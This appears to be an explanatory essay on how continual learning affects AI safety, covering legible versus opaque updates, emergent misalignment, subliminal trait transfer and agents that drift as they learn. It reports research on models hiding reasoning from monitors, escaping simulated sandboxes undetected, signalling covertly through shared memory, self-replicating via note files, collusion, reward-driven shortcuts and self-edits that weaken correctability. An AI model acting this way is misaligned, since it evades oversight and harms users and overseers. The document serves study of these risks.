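A *bounded* update can move a system only a limited distance from the version that testers examined. The first company can cap its file at 2,000 words, and if the assistant starts to behave oddly, it can empty the file and restore the tested assistant within minutes. The second company's assistant can drift any distance, because each night's adjustment starts from the previous night's result. Even if each update changed only 1% of the answers on a fixed test, a hundred updates could change them all. The company could restore the original weights to remove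 a fault, but it would also lose six months of useful lessons. But even a short text can do a lot of damage. xAI blamed three lines of instructions for much of Grok's behaviour in July 2025.

A *legible* update is one that people can read and understand. An employee of the first company might open the file, find "customers rate us higher when we leave out connection warnings", and delete the line. The second company's assistant stores the same lesson as tiny changes to billions of numbers, mixed with everything it learned about fares. Legible notes also allow a better filter, which checks what the system kept as well as what users showed it. Dangerous material that a hostile user fed in piece by piece would end up side by side in the file. Some designs fall in between, such as one that stores a network's internal activity in a form that corresponds to a particular piece of text. That form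 may be easier to interpret than ordinary weights.

Updates can also be *private* to one copy or *shared* among many. A lesson saved in one customer's file affects only that customer, while a lesson saved in a common file affects every conversation the next day. Nightly changes to the main weights reach every copy automatically, unless the company trains a separate add-on for each customer.

Sharing memory makes it harder to use one AI system to check another. Suppose a second copy of the assistant reviews the refunds that the first approves. If both use the same memory and people can't read it, the first could leave a signal there that only the second would recognise. If the company denies the reviewer that memory, the reviewer has less information than the system it is checking. A trusted older model could do the reviewing instead, but the company would have to hide that model's verdicts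 from the assistant, because an assistant that learned from them would in effect be training to get past the reviewer.

### The advantages of keeping lessons as text

A company can remove unwanted content from a text file far more reliably than from a set of weights. A monitor can also read the file for an overview of what the system has learned, as well as reading the system's reasoning about the current task.

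HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) describes commercial reasons to prefer text as well. Notes carry over when a company moves to a new model, but lessons in the weights have to be trained in again. Notes also keep a customer's private information out of training. A provider that runs one set of weights for everybody can process many customers' requests together, which is cheaper.

Developers could also make weight changes easier to control. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests not training the model on any output that a monitor rejects, and expects this to reduce ability only a little. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests training skills into a removable add-on, which would leave the original model intact, but is not sure how well this would work.

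### Why readable notes may not be enough

Text is easy to copy. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a file of lessons might take up a few kilobytes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a scenario in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents with them. An agent that keeps all its lessons in such files can reproduce itself without stealing any weights, if it can find another capable model to read them. The post generally favours text and considers spread through shared, unreadable memory the greater worry.

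A readable note can also have an effect that readers wouldn't guess. "Keep confirmations under three lines" looks like sensible advice, but it may have been kept because it cuts off the baggage fee on line four. Notes may also get harder to read. HunterJay proposes training models to write notes by scoring how well a fresh copy of the model performs with them, minus a penalty for length, and acknowledges that this could produce dense notes that are hard to follow.

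Experiments on written reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers, suggest that a model's account of its reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old. A later study by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava complicates the result by showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

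Giving a reviewer more text does not always help it find violations. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable, although OpenAI has not explained the drop in detection or disclosed how many records the comparison included. However, Exame cites research in which access to the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

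To find out why its assistant followed one lesson and ignored another, a company needs to see the reasoning that connects the notes to the action. That reasoning is becoming less visible. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

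The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested had managed six-minute problems. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In a study that Business Standard covered in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, 13 slightly older models followed such instructions in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases.

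AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor also caught almost every escape that needed the most complex steps. The results on reasoning come from explicit instructions, so they show what models can do but not how often they do it unprompted. None of the tests involved a memory store, but they weaken the assumption that people can see how a system uses its notes if it keeps them in plain language.

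### Whether text is enough

Companies can choose legible updates only if those updates work well enough, and HunterJay thinks they will for most tasks. After each task, the model would write short notes that every later copy reads at the start, and longer documentation that those copies can look up when needed. Current products already do this, though not very well. To write a good note, a model has to guess what a fresh copy won't know, and HunterJay expects models to get better at this as they become more capable.

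The *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, limits how many notes the model can use. In HunterJay's example, the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, leaving 500,000 for notes. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of notes each would fill that space in 50 days. By then the developer might have released a better model, which could compress the old notes and continue. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives less encouraging figures for a model that keeps a full record of its work.

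| What the window holds | Tokens | Work experience covered |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots of computer work | 1 million | Up to half an hour |
| Screenshots of computer work | 10 million | About 6 hours |
| Screenshots of computer work | 10 billion | 8 months |
| Text and audio only | About 40 million | Several months |
| Notes, at 10,000 tokens a day | 500,000 | 50 days |
| Notes, at 1,000 tokens a day | 500,000 | 500 days |

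HunterJay's plan therefore depends on the model discarding nearly everything and choosing well what to keep. This seems realistic for simple preferences. In the homework experiment, the two products that kept notes learned the student's wish about as fast as the assistant whose weights changed. But HunterJay has not tested the proposed training method.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, thinks this misses the main purpose of learning. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he distinguishes information, such as what is going on at work, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking. He argues that no set of notepads would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the twenty years in between. He also doubts that a language model with fixed weights could read a textbook on a wholly unfamiliar science and then criticise the field or build on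 it.

Byrnes bases his argument on how language models learn. Suppose someone trains a model to imitate a game-playing program as that program improves from novice to expert over a million rounds, then freezes the imitator's weights. Byrnes expects the imitator to reproduce the play it saw but not to keep improving beyond the program's level. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another system's weights using only temporary activity in its own network. He accepts that a model can imitate a few such changes, and that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could imitate them all. One commenter added that a model can carry out only about as many learning steps in a single pass as it has layers, however much text it receives.

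HunterJay disagrees that notes are a poor substitute for skill. A person reads perhaps 10 words a second and an AI system about 100,000, so a model reading its notes is closer to remembering than to looking things up. You could teach Claude an invented game, have it write down its mistakes, and expect the next copy to play better. A commenter replied that reaching the level of the best human chess players from notes and examples alone would be a fairer test, because some skills cannot usefully be written down.

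The two positions overlap more than they conflict. HunterJay is discussing ordinary jobs, while Byrnes is discussing what he calls open-ended learning, in which people invent new fields and then build others on them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes his view that language models cannot do this, and that if he is wrong, they would need to keep changing their weights to do it. He bases this prediction on how the models work, and solving hard problems within existing fields would not settle it. HunterJay's argument is enough for the booking assistant, because booking flights does not require inventing a new field.

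### Why developers might choose opaque updates anyway

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly release systems with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if readable notes turn out to be good enough for most office work. But once continued learning is common, it expects developers of openly available models to release systems with these opaque updates. If those systems proved much more capable, companies that preferred notes would come under pressure to switch. A travel company that kept a readable file might hold out against a rival that sold slightly more tickets, but probably not against one that sold twice as many.

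The pressure would be strongest in research, where Byrnes's argument applies. If work on mathematics or cancer needed models whose weights keep changing, companies might use such models internally, give a few trusted partners access, and release tested snapshots to everyone else as a bounded product. The least bounded learning would then take place inside the laboratory.

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continued learning is a major bottleneck. Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that learning through weight updates may be closer than people assume, and that it would undermine alignment research that assumes frozen weights. HunterJay expects developers to achieve such learning eventually if it offers any benefit.

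### Systems that change how they learn

The distinctions so far assume a fixed learning procedure. The second travel company's assistant changes every night, but engineers decide how ratings alter its weights. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, consider systems that can also edit that procedure. They argue that such a system must behave acceptably now and remain *teachable*, meaning that new human corrections can still change what it believes and does.

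The simplest example is a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. Suppose each update to the booking assistant equals *a* times what the ratings favour plus *b* times what staff corrections favour, and both *a* and *b* start at 1. Corrections tend to lower its ratings, so the assistant halves *b* every month. After six months *b* is 1/64, and staff need about 64 corrections to achieve what one did at release. The assistant still books trips well and runs its nightly update, but its owners can barely correct it, even though it has no goal of resisting them.

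Wang and colleagues argue that this differs from ordinary continual learning, in which people outside the system normally control the learning mechanism. Ordinary networks can also lose their ability to learn, but a self-editing system could select for that loss because it raises the system's score. They tested a small part of the idea by training two learners on the same artificial classification task, one up to a fixed limit and the other well past it, then giving both the same correction.

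| | Stopped at the limit | Trained past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Accuracy before the correction | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Gap between test error and training error | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| Improvement from the correction | 0.0050 | 0.0044 |

The learners looked equally competent, but the one that trained longer gained about 12% less from the correction. This is weak evidence because the gain varied by more than 0.003 either way, several times the difference between the learners' gains. The experimenters also decided how long each one trained, so neither learner altered its own procedure.

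Wang and colleagues propose allowing a self-edit only if it maintains or improves performance and leaves the system correctable. These two gates work only if the system cannot change them, so developers would have to put them in protected software or hardware, or leave approval to people. Noeri's customers already approve changes to their systems.

Most self-rewriting systems are still judged by a score that somebody else sets. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes adding an internal drive that decides which activities to continue, stop or change, and that keeps adapting after release. Shkolnikov's experiment simulates a simple organism searching for food. A small controller steers the body and never receives a reward, but its remaining life runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expires, a mutated copy of one that is still alive replaces it.

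In the first simulated world, the successful controllers pushed constantly backwards instead of learning to follow the food with their sensors. The push stopped the body from turning and, together with a built-in guidance signal, held it just inside the feeding area. A hand-built controller that used its sensors did better, but selection had converged on pushing backwards. In another world, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors partway through. Controllers frozen before the change steered away from the food, while a population that kept adapting learned the new arrangement.

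The same process that rescued the adapting controllers also produced the backward push. Shkolnikov has not tested the full proposal, in which the drive would direct a language model, but concludes that the authority to act should stay outside the part that adapts. Learning could then change what a system attempts, but not which attempts it is allowed to carry out.

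## Does learning one task change behaviour in others?

Even if a company gives the authority to act only to the parts of a system that don't learn, it still has to know how far the effects of learning spread. The view that a booking assistant can safely keep learning about fares assumes that this learning changes only how it handles fares. If learning one task can change its behaviour everywhere, restricting learning to the intended domain gives much less protection. Researchers have studied this mainly through *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples.

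### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

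As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same flawed code, presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, so the flaws alone cannot explain it. The two sets of examples were nearly identical, but in the original set an assistant slips security holes into the work of someone who trusts it, while in the control it does what a teacher asked.

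Even the affected model usually behaved well. Betley and colleagues found that it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect outside programming. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Copies of GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on the wrong answers but not when trained on the correct ones. When asked how to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously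 wrong ones, and a reviewer would be less likely to catch them.

A model trained on scores gets much less information about what kind of author to imitate than one trained on written answers, and a product that learns in use would more often learn from scores. Wang and colleagues therefore trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate replies. It became misaligned too, and the effect was much stronger in a version without safety training. In its reasoning, that version sometimes adopted a self-described "bad boy persona".

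The same team got a milder result in a more realistic experiment that rewarded models for cheating on real coding tasks. The models scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which this kind of cheating led to wider misbehaviour by agents.

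### How often the effect appears

In the largest comparison so far, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment. They then asked the models 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions from the field of the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control copies on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' behaviour barely changed.

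They express each change as a share of the room for getting worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A model that deceived in 50% of cases before training and 71% after it would score (0.71 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.42. The average over all behaviours and datasets ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not predict the score. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but Qwen3.8-27B's may be low because the study used low-rank adaptation, which reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. Ministral lost almost seven points on general ability tests, so part of its high score may reflect damage to its competence. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the figures don't show how much scores vary by chance between training runs.

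After training on insecure code, the original trigger, these models scored an average of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions but shifted by 0.18 towards discrimination. Gemma 4 31B seemed nearly unaffected overall, at 0.079, but shifted by 0.425 on deception. A company that used only the eight standard questions could therefore conclude that a model had not changed when it had.

All of these findings come from training on bad examples. Most of the evidence suggests that training on a harmless task has little effect on behaviour in others. *Objective Matters* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems and then testing it for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Small and medium amounts of training caused modest shifts, most too small to distinguish from chance. An assistant that gets better at finding fares is closer to this case. Learning to leave out the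 warning about the tight connection in Frankfurt is more like the insecure code, because the customer trusts the assistant and the omission works against her.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning on examples of sabotage strengthens a character the model has already learned to imitate. Language models learn many characters because their training text comes from every kind of author, and later training makes one of these, the helpful assistant, the default. Sabotage fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a helpful one, and strengthening that character also changes the model's answers on unrelated topics, such as dictators and making money quickly.

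Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million. One feature responded mostly to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on four open models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%, and weakening them brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

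Nadaf located the pattern before any harmful training. Qwen2.5-14B read identical replies twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious, and Nadaf recorded the difference in internal activity. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding Nadaf's pattern to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow task, so the method cannot yet remove the side effect while keeping the skill.

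Nadaf's comparison with the original control also gave the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found in a much larger model. Among judged answers, copies trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while copies trained on the control, the teaching version, were misaligned 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The two versions differed in the expected direction only in the first step of training, and only slightly.

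*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a second explanation, in which fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The two explanations are compatible, and either might account for a company's assistant becoming erratic. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to try to teach the model the narrow lesson without the broad one, but found no schedule that clearly did better.

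Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields produced more broad misalignment than mixing effects alone would explain. This is relevant to general assistants that learn after deployment, because they work in many fields. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, while question-and-answer pairs made from the same stories did. An assistant that learns from its own conversations would also be learning from data in question-and-answer form.

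### How much bad data it takes, and what undoes it

Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 answers that mixed good and bad ones. Health advice caused mild misalignment once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, while code required 75%. The suspect feature became more active at 5%, when the misalignment questions still detected no misalignment. An assistant whose training data contains a few bad habits among thousands of good bookings would probably fall below these thresholds. But the thresholds come from a single round of training, so they are weak evidence about small doses repeated every night for a year.

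The same team found the effect easy to reverse. After the GPT-4o copy had trained on 6,000 insecure programs, they trained it on secure ones, and about 120 examples brought misaligned answers down to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead brought them down to 0.5% in a similar number of steps. On a wider set of questions, every kind of misbehaviour declined, though some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The copy trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so unrelated good data seems to reduce misbehaviour outside coding more than it reduces insecure coding itself.

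If this held generally, a company could add a small set of good examples to each nightly update. Two later studies give reasons for doubt. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again, so the recovery had depended on a superficial feature of the text. OpenAI used a different model and different data, so its result may still hold, but there is no guarantee that it transfers.

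The other doubt is whether remedies remove misalignment completely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three: diluting bad data with good, retraining on good data afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted, much as the security course did. All three could lower misalignment on standard tests while leaving models as broadly misaligned as untreated ones when a certain cue appeared in the prompt. Such cues can be hard to guess in advance. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports on three model families trained on harmful examples with a cue and no good data. Their misbehaviour was also confined to prompts with the cue.

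Methods that prevent a system's character from changing may be more dependable. In *Objective Matters*, two training methods left the model's personality scores almost unchanged at every amount of training. One penalises the model for departing from the original model's outputs, so it works as a bounded update. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a method that acts during use. It keeps the model's default character stable by capping activity along the Assistant Axis, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to that character. Neither result covers months of real work, but both are evidence against the idea that any learning must erode a system's values.

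### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer could remove every bad example from the assistant's records and still leave data that passes on an unwanted trait. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and asked it only to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that was not a plain list, kept 10,000, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on them. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

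Students of teachers that favoured an animal named that animal more often, though Qwen2.5-7B students named dogs, tigers and elephants less often. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. Qwen students named Donald Trump in 0.06% of replies after training on neutral numbers and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher told to favour him. A simple classifier did barely better than chance at telling one teacher's numbers from neutral ones. Preferences transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, the model family with the highest emergent misalignment score in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, though the versions differed.

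Cloud and colleagues found that traits did not pass between models that started from different random weights, and gave a mathematical argument for why a shared start helps. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required, because both models must connect biases to patterns of numbers in the same way. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small models, mostly with 160 million weights. They counted the student models whose preference for the animal was stronger than that of every control.

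| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore do not strictly need a shared starting point, but most of the effect depends on one. This protects a company from traits in a rival's model much better than from traits in its own. A nightly update trains the booking assistant on its own transcripts from the day before, so teacher and student are almost the same model.

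Other results suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it worked only when the set of trainable weights added to the model (the LoRA adapter) was neither too small nor too large, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, so the claim that the effect is a LoRA artifact is too strong. The effect also depended on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of replies when its instructions matched those from training and in 12.9% when they were blank, compared with 8.9% before training.

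Mallen worried that traits might compound as they pass from copy to copy. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment that passed seven traits through repeated rounds of training. The traits usually faded or held steady, and in the rare cases where one grew stronger, the writing got worse. In Mallen's terms, each round produced about one copy of a trait or fewer. But every round restarted from the original model, which a nightly update would not do.

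### Systems that learn from their own experience

Researchers chose the training data in these experiments, but a product in use generates its own. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 study by Shao, Ren and colleagues, examines what happens in that case when updates change an agent's weights, its memory store, the tools it builds or adopts, or the workflow that arranges its steps.

| Update | Measure | Before | After | After a simple fix |
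|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion weights) | Safe replies to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion weights) | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals to adopt software with hidden malicious code | Not measured | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

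The most worrying type of result comes from changes to a model's weights. Absolute-Zero invents its own programming problems and learns by solving them, and its safety declined gradually over 200 training steps even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A 7-billion-weight agent that operates a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided. The Absolute-Zero result calls for some caution because its models started as raw language models, without the later training that teaches refusal. However, a 70-billion-weight model that had received such training also became less safe.

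In the memory experiment, the weights stayed fixed. A coding agent solved software problems for three rounds, wrote down the strategies that worked, and read these notes before receiving requests for malicious programs. The share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself lowered this to 13.1%. Even without recommending malicious code, advice on finishing programs may have made the agent more inclined to complete any program requested.

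Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories by hand in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models of 2025. With the histories, the models took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average. Without them, they never did. In one case an agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. A simulated service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then received a high rating for granting one unreasonable refund, and by round 60 was giving refunds freely. Agents changed gradually when they learned through weight updates, but a single remembered event could be enough to change the behaviour of an agent that learned through notes.

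In the tool experiments, the agents adopted malicious software because they did not notice that it was malicious, and nothing suggests that they would have noticed before they began learning. A warning in their instructions raised refusals from 7% to 69%. Continued learning exposes this weakness, since an agent that never adopts new tools never runs the risk, but the result is not evidence of drift. In the workflow experiment, a program searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. It settled on asking for three answers and picking one. The picking step favoured the most complete answer, which for a harmful request was the most harmful.

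*Alignment Tipping Process*, by Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), measures drift round by round. Agents could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer scored 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The agents were first given up to five easy problems, and could see their results, before moving on to hard ones. Two versions of Qwen3-4B had extra training to favour the tool, one on pairs of good and bad answers (DPO) and one by reinforcement learning (GRPO).

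| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at first → after five easy ones | Correct answers on hard problems, at first → after five easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

Extra training gave the agents a better start, but they ended no better than the plain model. Han and colleagues describe the drift as a move towards self-interest, but the payoffs in their experiment suggest otherwise. On an easy problem, skipping the tool raises the profit from 0.5 to 1.0. On a hard one, using the tool costs an extra 0.5 and a correct answer is worth 5.0, so the tool pays whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 10 points. If the lost tool use explains the lost accuracy, using the tool raised the chance of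 success by at least 22 points in every model. The agents gave up reward by carrying a habit from easy problems to hard ones, where it did not fit.

In a second test, eight agents chose whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% if enough of them joined in and lost 20% if too few did, while the others neither gained nor lost. When four colluders were enough, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Over three rounds in which every agent saw the others' results, collusion rose again when two or four colluders were enough, while failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. These agents did respond to rewards, but their learning was stored entirely in the record of past rounds, so deleting that record would have returned each agent to its tested state.

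### Telling a habit from an aim

Most of these experiments show that learning changed how a system tends to behave. Refusal rates fell, tools went unused, and a previously polite model recommended crime. The claim that a system gained a lasting new objective is stronger, because it implies that the system would find other means if the usual ones failed. Gong and colleagues also point out that studies such as those on emergent misalignment do not by themselves show drift across successive updates.

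Some of the evidence counts against the idea that these systems acquired new objectives. An assistant that wanted to hurt its users would have little reason to reveal this by recommending bank robbery. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic feature, the model answered in the style of a comically evil character, which looks like playing a role. The agents that stopped using their tool were also pursuing their reward poorly. The fact that further training quickly reverses the behaviour is weaker evidence than it may seem, because training can overwrite an objective as well as a habit if the system does nothing to prevent it.

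Other evidence suggests the change goes deeper than playing a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. On their scale, false statements normally fall at 0 and true ones at 1. They measured how far different kinds of training moved the scores of false statements that fitted the model's new character. They also tested whether Llama 3.3 70B defended these claims when challenged and used them in later reasoning.

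| Training | Movement of false statements towards "true" | Claims it defended | Claims it reasoned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to play a historical figure | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training as a historical figure | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The misaligned model shifted most on claims that denied atrocities or praised the people responsible for them. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their classifiers may detect how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it. Even if they do measure belief, a change in beliefs about history is different from a change in goals. The result still distinguishes emergent misalignment from role-play. Character training changed the model more deeply than ordinary role-play did, so developers might use the same method to establish a good character more firmly.

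A test for a new objective would have to put the habit and the aim in situations where they predict different conduct. For a model that has learned to write insecure code, three such situations might be these:

| Situation | If it has a habit of writing flawed code | If it aims to leave users exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A checker rejects every known flaw | It repeats the flaws or gives them up | It finds another way in, such as a weak default password |
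| The user wants a decoy server that intruders can break into | It writes the flaws, which happen to help | It lets intruders reach the real system |
| The user asks for help with a contract | It does the work, perhaps with an offensive remark | It looks for a clause that would harm the user, and stays polite |

Each of Betley's eight questions calls for a single reply, so a model has no chance to change its methods. A fair test would also need a control copy trained on the teaching version of the code, and a check that both copies can find the second route, because a model that fails to find it may only lack the skill.

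To show that an aim lasts, researchers would have to repeat the test after further ordinary work. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose pausing a system's learning at intervals to measure its capabilities and propensities, and each pause could include the three situations. Running them once with the memory store in place and once with it empty would show whether the change is in the notes or the weights. Shao and colleagues used handwritten histories, and the unsafe choices stopped when the histories were removed, so that effect would not appear in the run with an empty store. If the weights have changed, researchers also need a run with prompts that resemble the work the system learned from, because a misaligned model that has had corrective training may behave well on all other prompts.

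## Does learning from people's reactions teach a system to steer them?

A booking assistant that learns from star ratings can raise them by finding better flights, or by influencing the people who give them. Suppose the assistant is chatty, and that 60 of its 100 customers like this and give it 4.8 stars on average, while the other 40 prefer blunt answers and give it 3.8. If the chattiness drives away half of the second group, the overall average rises from 4.4 to 4.55, although no customer has received a better booking.

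This is a self-caused data shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the technical name and described two forms. A system can change who uses it, as the chatty assistant does, or change what the same people want. For instance, a false news story can make similar stories seem more believable to a reader, who is then more likely to click on them. Such shifts can also be welcome. A good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers brake and avoid the crashes it predicts.

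Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive exists from how it affects a learner. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *hidden* if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. A system may still fail to act on a revealed incentive, perhaps because it is too simple to work out which replies drive people away.

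The booking assistant has an incentive to lose its blunt customers, because its average rating rises once they are gone. The nightly update may keep the assistant from learning to act on that incentive. The update considers one conversation at a time, and a customer who is about to leave in annoyance gives a low rating. Developers who don't know that the limit to single conversations protects them could remove it by accident.

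### A game against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues built a small game to test which learning methods keep such an incentive hidden. They adapted the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both act selfishly. In their version, a single learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for a selfish move now | Reward for a cooperative move now |
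|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1/2 | −1 |
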